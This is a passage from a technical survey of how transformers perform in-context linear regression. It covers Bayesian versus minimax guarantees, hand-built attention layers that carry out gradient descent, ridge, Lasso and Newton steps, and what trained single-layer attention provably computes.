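The average-case guarantee weakens as a user's tasks become less like those in pretraining. If the user's tasks come from a distribution that makes no function more than ten times as likely as the prior did, the user's average error is at most ten times the average under the prior. If the prior gave a task no probability, the guarantee doesn't bound the error on that task. A minimax guarantee still does, provided that the function belongs to the class and the inputs and noise satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

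Pretraining minimises average error, so by itself it leads towards an average-case guarantee. A worst-case guarantee for a transformer needs a separate proof about its weights. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs weights for linear regression that illustrate both. One set approximates least squares, and its excess risk is of order dσ²/N, the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. Another set approximates ridge regression and comes close to the smallest average risk under a Gaussian prior.

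The smallest possible average error never exceeds the smallest possible worst-case error. Wakayama and Suzuki extend this to priors that mix several families, proving that the posterior variance is at most the minimax risk of the family the task came from, plus a term for identifying that family. This term shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations if each new demonstration favours the true family on average. A broad pretraining mixture therefore adds little error, as long as it includes the task's own family.

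Trained transformers sometimes do better on unfamiliar tasks than the posterior mean would. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on linear functions in ten dimensions, with weight vectors drawn from a cap of the unit sphere (all directions within a chosen angle of a fixed axis). The posterior mean is an average of vectors in the cap, so it can't equal a vector on the far side of the sphere, however many demonstrations that vector generates.

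When the cap extended less than about 120 degrees from the axis, the trained models also did poorly on distant tasks. Above that angle, they predicted well for every direction, including those within 60 degrees of the opposite pole, which pretraining had left out. With label noise of variance 0.25, the threshold was about 135 degrees. The models trained on wide caps beat the posterior mean outside the cap because they had not learned the pretraining prior exactly. Models trained on narrow caps, however, were more accurate than least squares on short prompts from familiar tasks.

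### How closely trained transformers follow ridge

In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of whether transformers approach this benchmark. Each sequence contained 40 input-output pairs from a linear function in eight dimensions, with inputs and weight vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. After searching over depth, width and number of attention heads, they chose a decoder with 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and four heads. They trained it for 500,000 steps, with 64 sequences per step.

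They gave the transformer and several textbook methods the same prompts and measured the average squared difference between their predictions. This is a stricter test than comparing accuracy, because two methods can be equally accurate and still disagree on most prompts.

Without noise, the transformer's predictions agreed closely with those of least squares, even with fewer than eight demonstrations. The squared difference, divided by the dimension, was below 0.01 at almost every prompt length. Agreement with nearest neighbours and with a single step of gradient descent was much worse. The posterior mean coincides with least squares as the noise goes to zero, so this result did not yet show which of the two the transformer follows.

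Akyürek and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to the labels and varied both σ² and ψ². For prompts with fewer than eight demonstrations, they looked for the ridge penalty whose predictions were closest to the transformer's. At every setting it was σ²/ψ², the penalty that minimises the average error. They did not build ridge regression or this penalty into the training procedure.

Smaller networks behaved differently. In a further experiment without noise, one-layer models were closest to a single step of gradient descent, although the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more layers to least squares. Least squares is the best predictor for noiseless data, so the mid-sized models were shrinking their estimates with no noise to justify it. Width had a similar effect to depth.

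Even the large model did not reproduce the ridge formula exactly. A ridge prediction is a linear function of the query, but the transformer's prediction was not fully linear when the prompt had few demonstrations.

Later work has confirmed the main finding in other settings. In Wakayama and Suzuki's three-family experiment, at the highest noise level (a standard deviation of 0.5) and after five demonstrations, the transformer's error was 0.338 and the posterior mean's was 0.317. According to Goddard and colleagues' results, the finding holds only for tasks that resemble those in pretraining.

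Comparing mean predictions does not always show which posterior a network has learned, because different posteriors can have the same mean. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example with two coefficients and the single demonstration x = (1, 1), y = 1. The posterior mean of the coefficients is (0.5, 0.5) under both a Gaussian prior and a prior that makes many coefficients zero, so both predict 0 at the query (1, −1). But the Gaussian prior makes values near 0 the most likely at that query, while the other prior puts most of the probability on two separate values, one on each side of 0.

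Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer to output a probability distribution over labels so that they could recover more than the mean. They let it continue a prompt by sampling labels for new random inputs, then fitted a weight vector to the completed sequence by least squares. Repeating this many times gave a distribution of weight vectors. For a model trained on eight distinct tasks, this distribution closely matched the exact posterior when the prompt came from one of those tasks. When the prompt came from a new task, it matched neither the posterior for the eight tasks nor the one for a Gaussian prior. Aswadi and colleagues could not determine whether the model really departs from both posteriors or whether their method fails on such prompts.

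Matching ridge regression doesn't show how a network computes its answer, since matrix inversion and many steps of gradient descent lead to the same solution. Theorists have worked out the calculation mostly for simplified models, and according to *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), it is still unclear whether their conclusions apply to standard transformers trained end to end.

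## How can a forward pass carry out regression?

Gradient descent reaches a regression estimate by repeated small corrections. It starts from a guess w, usually zero, and moves w in the direction that lowers the error on the demonstrations fastest. If that error is (1/2N)·Σ(w·x_i − y_i)², one step is

w ← w + A·(1/N)·Σ(y_i − w·x_i)·x_i.

A is usually a number, the step size, but it can also be a d-by-d matrix, which makes the steps longer in some directions than in others. The update is a sum over demonstrations, and attention layers compute such sums.

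### One attention layer as one gradient step

From w = 0, the first step gives w = A·(1/N)·Σ y_i·x_i, so the prediction is

x_queryᵀ·A·(1/N)·Σ y_i·x_i.

A linear attention layer can output exactly this number. In the formula E + W^PV·E·(Eᵀ·W^KQ·E)/N, let the top-left d-by-d block of W^KQ be a symmetric matrix A, let the bottom-right entry of W^PV be 1, and let all other entries of both matrices be zero. The layer then processes the query's column as follows.

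1. The column's score with column i is x_iᵀ·A·x_query, because the zeros in W^KQ remove the labels from the comparison.
2. The product W^PV·E keeps only the bottom row of the prompt, y₁, …, y_N, 0.
3. The layer multiplies these labels by the scores, divides the sum by N, and adds the result to the 0 in the query's label slot.

The slot now holds (1/N)·Σ y_i·x_iᵀ·A·x_query, which is the prediction above. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gave this construction with A as a scalar step size. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) analysed it with A as a matrix. The next section covers which A training produces.

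### Stacking layers

To take more steps, change the sign of A in W^KQ. A layer then subtracts from each label the part that the current step explains. Suppose that the label slot of demonstration i holds the residual r_i = y_i − w·x_i. The next layer changes it to

r_i − x_iᵀ·A·(1/N)·Σ_j r_j·x_j,

which is the residual after one more gradient step. The query's slot started at 0, so it holds −w·x_query, and the model reads off its prediction by reversing the sign. Because this slot is no longer zero after the first layer, later layers must leave the query's column out of their sums.

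The demonstrations are again (1, 1.5) and (2, 1.0), the step size is 0.2, and the query is 3. One step changes the slope from w to w + 0.1·(3.5 − 5w).

| Layers | Label slot at x = 1 | Label slot at x = 2 | Query slot | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.30 | −1.05 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.975 | −0.05 | −1.575 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.8875 | −0.225 | −1.8375 | 0.6125 |

With more layers the slope tends to the least squares value, 0.70.

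The construction needs each input and its label in the same column, but GPT-style prompts put them in separate positions. An extra attention layer can first copy each label next to its input. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on such prompts and found that it reached the accuracy of one gradient step rather than two. They also found signs that the first layer was doing this copying.

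### Stopping early

Each step in the example halves the distance to 0.70, so L layers give a slope of (1 − 0.5^L)·0.70. Ridge regression also shrinks the least squares slope, to 0.583 when σ = ψ = 1, so limiting the number of layers can have a similar effect to a ridge penalty. Averaged over tasks and noise, the squared error of the slope is 0.300 after one layer, 0.175 after two, 0.169 after three and 0.180 after four. It then rises towards 0.2, the error of least squares. The error of ridge regression is 0.167. If the noise variance is 4 instead of 1, one layer is best, with an error of 0.45 compared with 0.80 for least squares.

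With several inputs, early stopping shrinks the least squares coefficients most in the directions where noise affects them most. If the inputs have mean square λ along a principal direction (an eigenvector of XᵀX/N), then L steps of size η recover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)^L of the least squares coefficient in that direction. For η = 0.5 and five steps, this is 97 percent where λ = 1 and 23 percent where λ = 0.1. The noise in the least squares coefficient has variance σ²/(Nλ), which is ten times as large where λ = 0.1.

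The fixed step size is also a weakness. In the example, tripling the inputs changes the factor from 0.5 to 1 − 22.5·0.2 = −3.5, so each layer increases the error. Von Oswald and colleagues saw the error rise quickly on larger inputs, both for one step of gradient descent and for a trained layer.

### Ridge regression and the Lasso

Ridge regression adds a multiple of w to the gradient, so the network has to keep track of w itself. The construction in *Transformers as Statisticians* stores the current estimate of w in spare rows of every column and updates it once per attention layer. A final layer takes the inner product of the estimate and the query. Attention in this construction replaces negative scores with zero, but two heads can recover the raw score t, because t = max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0).

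Write the ridge objective as (1/2N)·Σ(w·x_i − y_i)² + (λ/2)·|w|², where the best λ for a Gaussian prior is σ²/(Nψ²). Suppose the eigenvalues of XᵀX/N lie between α and β, no input is longer than B_x, and the ridge solution is no longer than B_w/2. Then a transformer with at most three heads per layer and

L = ⌈2κ·log(B_x·B_w/(2ε))⌉ + 1 layers, where κ = (β + λ)/(α + λ),

predicts within ε of ridge regression. The same weights work for every prompt that meets these conditions. For α = 0.1, β = 1 and B_x·B_w/(2ε) = 1,000, the formula gives 140 layers without a penalty and 77 with λ = 0.1. The penalty saves layers because it raises the smallest eigenvalue proportionally more than the largest.

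The Lasso penalises λ·Σ|w_j| instead, which sets many coefficients exactly to zero. Its version of gradient descent follows each step with soft-thresholding. This moves every coefficient u towards zero by τ = ηλ, and sets it to zero if it was within τ of zero. As a formula,

soft(u) = u + τ − max(u + τ, 0) + max(u − τ, 0).

This has the form of a feed-forward layer with two hidden units per coefficient, except for the added constant τ, which the preceding attention layer can supply. In the example with λ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.05 and the slope goes from 0.30 to 0.45 to 0.525, approaching 0.60. With many uncorrelated features, the threshold keeps an irrelevant coefficient at zero as long as λ exceeds the average product of the noise and that feature. The earlier bound of 0.15 for 500 features and 1,000 demonstrations therefore indicates how large λ should be.

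The general Lasso construction in *Transformers as Statisticians* uses ⌈β·B_w²/ε⌉ + 1 layers, with two heads and feed-forward width at most 2d. The tolerance ε is the allowed gap between the Lasso objective achieved and its minimum, and B_w/2 bounds the size of the Lasso solution. For β = 2, B_w = 2 and ε = 0.01, this gives 801 layers. Halving ε roughly doubles the depth for Lasso but adds only 2κ·log 2 layers for ridge.

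A sharper analysis covers functions with only s non-zero coefficients, standard Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise. If the true coefficient vector has length at most B, about (B²/σ²)·(1 + d/N) layers are enough, up to logarithmic factors. With probability at least 1 − δ over the demonstrations, the excess risk is then at most a constant times σ²·s·log(d/δ)/N, compared with dσ²/N for least squares. When d = 1,000 and s = 5, s·log d is about 35, so the Lasso can succeed with far fewer than d demonstrations.

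Recent proofs still use the same technique. Ching and colleagues stack about log N approximate gradient steps, one per layer, to get within a constant times 1/N of the best coefficients. *Transformers as Statisticians* also combines several such solvers in one network that chooses between them, which matters when the noise level is unknown.

### Newton-type methods

Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The largest eigenvalue of S = XᵀX limits the step size, so the estimate barely moves in directions with small eigenvalues. The number of steps needed to reach error ε grows like κ·log(1/ε), where κ is now the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S.

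Newton's iteration instead approximates the inverse of S by repeating

M ← 2M − M·S·M,

and then computes w = M·Xᵀy. In the example S = 5, so the inverse is 0.2. Starting from M = 0.1, the iteration gives 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992, and the slope goes from 0.35 to 0.525, 0.656 and 0.697. Gradient descent from the same starting slope reaches only 0.656 after three more steps. It halves the remaining error each time, whereas Newton's iteration squares the remaining fraction: 0.5, 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0039.

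The number of steps Newton's iteration needs grows like log κ + log log(1/ε). For example, suppose κ = 100 and every coefficient must be within 0.1 percent of its least squares value. Gradient descent with a step size of one over the largest eigenvalue of S takes 688 steps, while Newton's iteration takes 17 if it starts from S divided by the square of that eigenvalue.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, fit one iteration into one layer without storing M. Column i holds x_i and the product M·x_i. Since S is the sum of the matrices x_j·x_jᵀ,

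M·S·M·x_i = Σ_j (M·x_j)·⟨M·x_j, x_i⟩,

which is an attention sum with values M·x_j and scores ⟨M·x_j, x_i⟩. The attention layer subtracts half of this from M·x_i, and the feed-forward layer doubles the result. Three layers set up the starting value and five turn the final M into a prediction.

*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction with linear attention that needs only three extra layers. The network stores full d-by-d matrices across its columns, which takes 4d + 3 rows, whereas gradient descent needs no extra memory for such matrices. The network can also perform ridge regression by inverting S plus a multiple of the identity matrix.

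| Construction | Layers | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge by gradient descent, *Transformers as Statisticians* | ⌈2κ·log(B_x·B_w/(2ε))⌉ + 1 | prediction within ε of ridge |
| Lasso, *Transformers as Statisticians* | ⌈β·B_w²/ε⌉ + 1 | objective within ε of its minimum |
| Newton's iteration, Fu and colleagues | k + 8 | k iterations |
| Newton's iteration, Giannou and colleagues | k + 3 | k iterations |

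### Which method do trained models resemble?

The evidence suggests that a single layer of linear attention carries out regression by gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on noiseless linear functions of ten inputs, with ten demonstrations in each prompt. Its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient descent step with the best step size. After a rescaling, they could average the trained weights with weights constructed to perform this step without changing the error.

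Deeper linear-attention models achieve lower error than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues closely matched a five-layer model with a variant of gradient descent called GD++, in which each layer also multiplies the inputs by I − γ·XᵀX. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. If two directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, then γ = 0.5 changes them to 0.25 and 0.09. Their ratio falls from 10 to 2.8, so the next gradient step makes progress in both directions.

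Fu and colleagues studied a full 12-layer GPT-2-style model trained on the noiseless 20-dimensional task of Garg and colleagues. They refitted the output map at every layer to get a prediction from each, then found the number of gradient steps or Newton iterations whose errors were most similar to that layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth.

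They then used inputs with κ = 100 and drew new principal directions for every prompt, so that no fixed matrix A could correct the imbalance. The transformer was about as accurate as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. The transformer had only 12 layers, so one step per layer cannot explain this result, and neither can their own construction, which would need 29 layers for 21 iterations.

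These results rule out plain gradient descent for this model, but they do not show that it uses Newton's iteration specifically. BFGS, another method that uses curvature, matched the layers in the same way, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. They also cite later work in which a variant of gradient descent behaves like Newton's iteration.

Giannou and colleagues trained linear-attention models on ten-dimensional functions and found that their outputs fell between those of Newton's iteration and a third-order version of it. They explain this by the powers of a matrix that each method can produce. A linear attention layer multiplies three copies of its input, so two layers can produce the ninth power, which lies between the seventh power reached by two rounds of Newton's iteration and the seventeenth reached by two rounds of the third-order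 version. On inputs well outside the training range, the models no longer computed a linear function.

### Noisy labels, extra steps and sampled paths

Most of these experiments have noiseless labels, where more steps can only help. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) analyse many steps with noisy labels. Their model runs a single linear attention layer repeatedly, as when a language model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Each run appends a column containing an updated estimate of the regression weights. If the current estimate is w, the attention score for demonstration i is the residual w·x_i − y_i and the value is −η·x_i, so the new column contains the estimate after one more gradient step of size η.

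The coefficients are Gaussian with variance ψ², and the label noise has mean zero and variance σ². The eigenvalues of the input covariance fall like 1, 2^−(r+1), 3^−(r+1) and so on, for some r ≥ 1. Up to constant factors, and for t up to a limit that grows with the size of the problem, the excess risk after t steps is at most

ψ²·(1/(tη))^(r/(r+1)) + (σ²/N)·(tη)^(1/(r+1)),

with high probability over the inputs. The first term is what the steps have not yet learned, and the second is the noise they have fitted. For r = 3, N = 100 and σ = ψ = 1, the expression is 0.196 at tη = 10, 0.055 at tη = 300 and 0.101 at tη = 10,000. The best tη is proportional to Nψ²/σ², the reciprocal of the best ridge penalty λ, so noisier labels call for fewer steps.

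Language models choose their words partly at random, and users often sample several answers and combine them. Chen and colleagues imitate this by adding random noise to w after every step and averaging the final estimates of many paths. If the noise does not depend on w, the average path is ordinary gradient descent, so sampling gives no improvement over it.

Noise that scales with w does help. In the proof, each step multiplies w by I − ξξᵀ, where the entries of the random vector ξ have variance s². On average, this multiplies w by 1 − s², and the shrinkage acts like a ridge penalty. In the two-demonstration example with s² = 1/11, the average slope tends to exactly the ridge estimate, 0.583, instead of 0.70.

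With s² of order 1/d and N proportional to ηd, the bound for averaged paths stays of order (ηd)^(−r/(r+1)) however long the paths are, while the bound for plain gradient descent grows with t. Averaging therefore protects against running too long, but for a fixed step size it needs on the order of d^((2r+1)/(r+1)) paths, or about 3,200 for r = 3 and d = 100, ignoring constants. Plain gradient descent has a bound of the same order if it stops after about d steps, and a single path that shrinks w by a factor of 1 − s² at every step would follow the average without any sampling.

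Sampling has a clearer advantage when the coefficients are discrete. Suppose exactly one of d coefficients is 1, the others are 0, and the prompt contains one noiseless demonstration. The label equals the input entry whose coefficient is 1, which identifies that coefficient. A path that always takes the most probable next estimate tends to get stuck in a cycle, and finds the answer with probability at most 2/d + 2^(1−d), or about 0.2 for d = 10. Random paths explore more, and Chen and colleagues prove that a majority vote over long paths succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2^(1−d). With many demonstrations, both methods succeed.

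### Existence and training

All the constructions in this section set the weights by hand, and Chen and colleagues also assume their layer instead of training it. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but pretraining has to find weights by solving a non-convex problem and may stop at a different solution.

For deep networks, little has been proved about where training stops. Ahn and colleagues prove that the loss of a multi-layer linear-attention model can be almost flat at weights that perform gradient descent preconditioned by a multiple of the inverse input covariance. A flat point need not be a minimum, and they show that the loss can have several flat points. In their experiments with three layers and five inputs, training approached these weights.

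*Transformers as Statisticians* proves a guarantee only for the pretrained weights with the smallest pretraining loss in a bounded set. The proof assumes that training finds these weights. It requires only that they predict about as well as the constructed algorithm, so they need not carry it out. In practice, training may not find such weights. In Giannou and colleagues' construction, every added layer performs another Newton iteration, but their trained linear-attention models hardly improved beyond four layers, which they attribute to limitations of the training process.

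## What does a trained attention layer compute, and with what error?

For a single layer of linear attention, Zhang and colleagues proved where training ends. They analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the loss averaged over infinitely many pretraining prompts. Each prompt has N₀ demonstrations with exact labels from its own linear function, whose coefficients are standard Gaussian. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and the same covariance matrix Λ in every prompt. From suitable starting weights, gradient flow reaches a global minimum of this loss, and the trained layer predicts

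ŷ = x_queryᵀ · Γ⁻¹ · (1/N)·Σ y_i·x_i, where Γ = (1 + 1/N₀)·Λ + (tr(Λ)/N₀)·I.

This is one gradient step from zero with the matrix A = Γ⁻¹. If the test prompt is long, the average of y_i·x_i is close to Λw. If the pretraining prompts were long too, Γ is close to Λ, so Γ⁻¹ roughly cancels Λ and the prediction is close to w·x_query.

### Why the starting weights matter

The loss is not convex, because the prediction multiplies weights from W^PV by weights from W^KQ. In one dimension, W^PV and W^KQ each have one relevant weight, v and u respectively, and the prediction depends on them only through their product. The loss is quadratic in uv, with its minimum at uv = 1/Γ. As a function of u and v, it also has a saddle point at u = v = 0, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its minimum.

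Gradient flow changes u at the rate v·g and v at the rate u·g, where g is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the product uv. Therefore, u² − v² stays constant. If u and v start at the same value s, they stay equal as u² approaches 1/Γ.

Zhang and colleagues use the same balance in d dimensions. They set the label entry of W^PV to s and the input block of W^KQ to s times a positive semidefinite matrix, which may be random, whose squared entries sum to 1. Every other entry starts at zero, and those that could affect the prediction stay at zero. The scale must satisfy s²·‖Γ‖·√d < 2, where ‖Γ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Γ. In one dimension, this means that the loss starts below its value at the saddle point. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so it cannot end at the saddle point. The proof also shows that the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of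 the remaining gap to the minimum, so training cannot stall before reaching the minimum. They left other starting points to future work.

### Label noise as a penalty

The shrinkage factor given earlier for noisy labels is a special case of a formula that Wu and colleagues proved for any input covariance. They merge the weights into a single d-by-d matrix A, which makes the loss convex. If the coefficients have variance ψ² and the noise has variance σ², the unique minimiser is

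A* = ( ((N₀ + 1)/N₀)·Λ + ((tr(Λ) + σ²/ψ²)/N₀)·I )⁻¹.

Without noise this is Γ⁻¹. (Wu and colleagues also bound how many tasks stochastic gradient descent needs to get close to A*, which a later section covers.)

Ridge regression multiplies the same average of y_i·x_i by

( XᵀX/N + (σ²/(Nψ²))·I )⁻¹.

Both formulas add σ²/ψ², divided by the number of demonstrations, to every eigenvalue before inverting. This shrinks the prediction, most strongly in directions where the inputs vary little. The term comes from an explicit penalty on the coefficients in ridge regression, and from pretraining on noisy prompts in the attention layer, where omitting it would raise the average loss.

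A* contains the typical covariance Λ where the ridge matrix has the prompt's own XᵀX/N, and it has an extra term, (Λ + tr(Λ)·I)/N₀. This term is a second penalty that compensates for the variation of XᵀX/N between prompts, and it remains even when the labels have no noise.

Take Λ = I, d = 10, σ = ψ = 1 and N = N₀ = 40. Then A* is 40/52 times the identity matrix. The number 52 comes from the variance of the jth entry of the average of y_i·x_i, which the layer uses as an estimate of the coefficient w_j. That variance is 1.3, made up of

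- 1 from w_j itself,
- 0.05 because the average of the squared jth inputs is not exactly 1,
- 0.225 from the other nine coefficients, through chance correlations between the inputs,
- 0.025 from label noise.

The best multiplier for such an estimate is 1/1.3 = 40/52, which leaves an error of 1 − 40/52 = 12/52 for each coefficient. Over ten coefficients, the excess risk is 120/52, or about 2.31.

Least squares has an excess risk of σ²d/(N − d − 1) = 10/29, or about 0.34, and ridge with the best penalty reaches about 0.33. Least squares inverts the XᵀX of the actual prompt, which removes the second and third contributions and leaves only the error from label noise. The layer's matrix is fixed, so it can only limit the error from those contributions by shrinking its estimate. With exact labels, the layer would still have an excess risk of 2.16, while least squares would make no error. Label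 noise therefore accounts for only about 0.15 of the layer's excess risk of 2.31.

### When the layer nearly matches ridge regression

Wu and colleagues prove that the layer's average excess risk is within a constant factor of ridge's if test prompts are about as long as pretraining prompts and the variance of the function's output, ψ²·tr(Λ), is at most a constant times the noise variance σ². The example doesn't meet the second condition, because its output variance is 10 and its noise variance is 1. If the noise variance is raised to 10, the layer's excess risk is 3.44, compared with about 2.4 for ridge and 3.45 for least squares. The noise then causes so much error for every method that the layer's inability to invert XᵀX matters much less.

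N₀ fixes the strength of the penalty, so a layer pretrained on long prompts shrinks too little on short ones. Suppose the eigenvalues of Λ are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and N is well below N₀. Up to constants, ridge has an excess risk of 1/√N and the layer has √N₀/N. With N₀ = 100·N, the layer's error is about ten times ridge's. If the eigenvalues instead halve at each step, the errors are (log N)/N and (log N₀)/N, so the mismatch raises the error much less.

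### The error on a test prompt

The exact error formula by Zhang and colleagues, mentioned earlier for noisy labels, requires test inputs with the pretraining distribution, but the labels need not come from a linear function. Let a = Λ⁻¹·E[y·x] be the coefficients of the best linear predictor, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of y·x. Then

Risk = E[(a·x − y)²] + (1/N)·tr(Σ·Γ⁻²·Λ) + (1/N₀²)·aᵀ·Γ⁻²·Λ·(Λ + tr(Λ)·I)²·a.

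The first term is the risk of the best linear predictor, which is σ² for a linear function with noisy labels. The second is the error from averaging only N demonstrations. The third, which does not depend on N, comes from the shrinkage the layer learned in pretraining.

For linear labels, noise adds σ²Λ to Σ and therefore adds (σ²/N)·tr(Λ²·Γ⁻²) to the risk. This trace is less than d because each eigenvalue of Γ is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue of Λ. The noise thus adds at most σ²d/N to the risk, which is the bound stated earlier for any independent noise with finite variance.

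When Λ = I, the layer multiplies the average of y_i·x_i by c = N₀/(N₀ + d + 1), and the excess risk is

c²·((d + 1)·|w|² + dσ²)/N + (1 − c)²·|w|².

The table evaluates this for d = 10, σ = 1, N₀ = 40 and |w|² = 10, the average for standard Gaussian coefficients.

| Demonstrations at test time | From label noise | From variation in the inputs | From pretraining on 40 demonstrations | Total | Least squares |
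|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.154 | 1.692 | 0.465 | 2.31 | 0.345 |
| 400 | 0.015 | 0.169 | 0.465 | 0.65 | 0.026 |
| 4,000 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.465 | 0.48 | 0.003 |

The total error never falls below 0.465, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. The layer always multiplies its estimate by c = 40/51, which suits prompts of 40 demonstrations but is too small for longer ones. Pretraining on 400 demonstrations per prompt would bring c closer to 1 and lower the floor to 0.007, because the error depends on the square of 1 − c. Noisy pretraining labels raise the floor slightly. With 40 demonstrations per pretraining prompt and σ = 1, c is 40/52 and the floor is 0.533.

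### New tasks and new input distributions

Suppose that both kinds of prompt are long and that the test inputs have covariance Λ_new. The layer then predicts approximately

x_queryᵀ · Λ⁻¹ · Λ_new · w.

If Λ_new = Λ, the two matrices cancel for every coefficient vector w, including those that pretraining would almost never have produced. The layer can therefore handle a new linear task, although at a fixed prompt length its error grows in proportion to the size of the coefficients. The query may also come from a different distribution, because only the demonstrations determine Λ_new. Short prompts are an exception, since the layer predicts zero if Λ = I and the query is perpendicular to every demonstration input.

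Under covariate shift the matrices no longer cancel. If all the test inputs are three times as large as in pretraining, Λ_new = 9Λ and the prediction is nine times the correct output. The mean squared error is then 64 times the mean square of the correct output, an error that least squares does not make.

Varying the input covariance during pretraining does not solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues drew a new diagonal covariance matrix for each prompt and proved that gradient flow again reaches a global minimum, but the layer at that minimum predicts poorly. With long prompts, it multiplies the estimate for each coordinate by a fixed number b. If that coordinate has variance λ, the expected error is proportional to E[λ·(bλ − 1)²], which is smallest at b = E[λ²]/E[λ³]. For exponentially distributed variances with mean 1, this gives b = 2/6 = 1/3, so the layer gets a coordinate right only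 if its variance is 3. Its average error is a third of the error from always predicting zero, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. This error comes from the architecture, since training has already found the best weights.

Larger networks do better. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on 20-dimensional linear functions, with 40, 70 or 100 demonstrations per prompt. They trained some only on inputs with identity covariance, and others on inputs with random diagonal covariances whose entries were exponentially distributed. The models trained on identity covariance predicted well on random covariances, but failed when those variances were multiplied by four or nine. Training on random covariances improved predictions at the larger scales, but at nine times the variance the models still did not match least squares.

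In all of these models, error rose sharply once the test prompt was longer than the pretraining prompts. The formula for the linear layer does not predict this rise. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it comes from the position encodings, the learned vectors that mark each place in the prompt, because training never updates the vectors for places beyond the length of the pretraining prompts.

### Softmax attention

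He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, studied the training of a single softmax attention layer with several heads. The demonstrations and pretraining targets contain Gaussian noise, and the coefficients have variance 1/d, so the function's output has variance 1.

The experiments started from random weights. After training, positive heads gave more weight to demonstrations whose inputs resembled the query, while negative heads favored demonstrations whose inputs pointed in the opposite direction. The layer subtracted the negative heads' weighted average of the labels from the positive heads' average. Any remaining heads contributed nothing.

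To see what this computes, write s_i for the inner product x_i·x_query and s̄ for its average. With a small scale γ, the softmax weight of demonstration i is about (1 + γ(s_i − s̄))/N in a positive head and (1 − γ(s_i − s̄))/N in a negative one. If μ is the size of the output weight, the difference is

ŷ ≈ 2μγ · (1/N)·Σ (s_i − s̄)·y_i.

An attention layer with two heads computes a gradient step after subtracting the average input. A single head cannot cancel the constant part of its weights, and it had a higher error in the experiments. Using more than two heads did not reduce the error further.

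Training sets 2μγ to about N₀/(N₀ + d + dσ²). In the same setting, A* multiplies by N₀/(N₀ + d + 1 + dσ²), which differs only by the extra 1 in the denominator. For d = 5, N₀ = 40 and σ² = 0.1, the two factors are 0.88 and 0.86, so noise acts as nearly the same penalty in both architectures. He et al. also prove that the trained predictor's risk is within a constant factor of the best possible. Their training analysis is limited because it follows gradient descent on an approximation to the loss and starts from heads that already have the simple form seen in the experiments.

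*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2025) instead extends the theorem for linear attention to a single softmax head. Softmax weights the demonstrations in proportion to exp(x_iᵀ·U·x_query), where U is the input block of the merged key-query matrix. Applying these weights to a Gaussian distribution shifts its mean but leaves its shape unchanged. In an infinitely long prompt, the mean input moves from 0 to Λ·U·x_query, so the mean label moves to wᵀ·Λ·U·x_query, which is exactly the output of linear attention.

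Boursier and Boyer then show that training on long finite prompts stays close to this limit. For any tolerance, if the prompts are long enough, gradient flow started as in Zhang and colleagues' theorem ends within that tolerance of the lowest possible risk. The inputs may have any invertible covariance matrix. The theorem assumes noiseless labels, but Boursier and Boyer remark that it extends to noisy ones, because noise changes the variance of the labels but not their covariance with the inputs. In their experiments with noise variance 0.1, the risks of softmax and linear attention both approached the noise level as prompts grew, and linear attention had the lower risk at each length.

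The theorem does not specify how long the prompts must be. The limiting weights suggest that they could need to be very long in high dimensions. For standard Gaussian inputs, these weights give the scores x_iᵀ·U·x_query a variance of about √d, so a few large exponentials dominate the average. This makes the average about as noisy as an unweighted average of N/exp(√d) labels, where exp(√d) is about 9 for d = 5 and 22,000 for d = 100. Training on shorter prompts may produce smaller scores that avoid some of this noise, as the paired heads of He and colleagues do.

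Nearly all proofs about training softmax attention concern a single layer. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) lists only two exceptions, both about learning discrete causal graphs rather than regression.

### Nonlinear targets

Zhang and colleagues' risk formula covers nonlinear test functions, for which the layer can only approach the best linear predictor. In *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask whether pretraining on nonlinear functions changes this. Their labels are y = f(w·x) + z, where f is the same for all tasks, w varies between tasks, and w·x is approximately standard Gaussian. Such functions are called single-index models because they depend on the input only through one direction.

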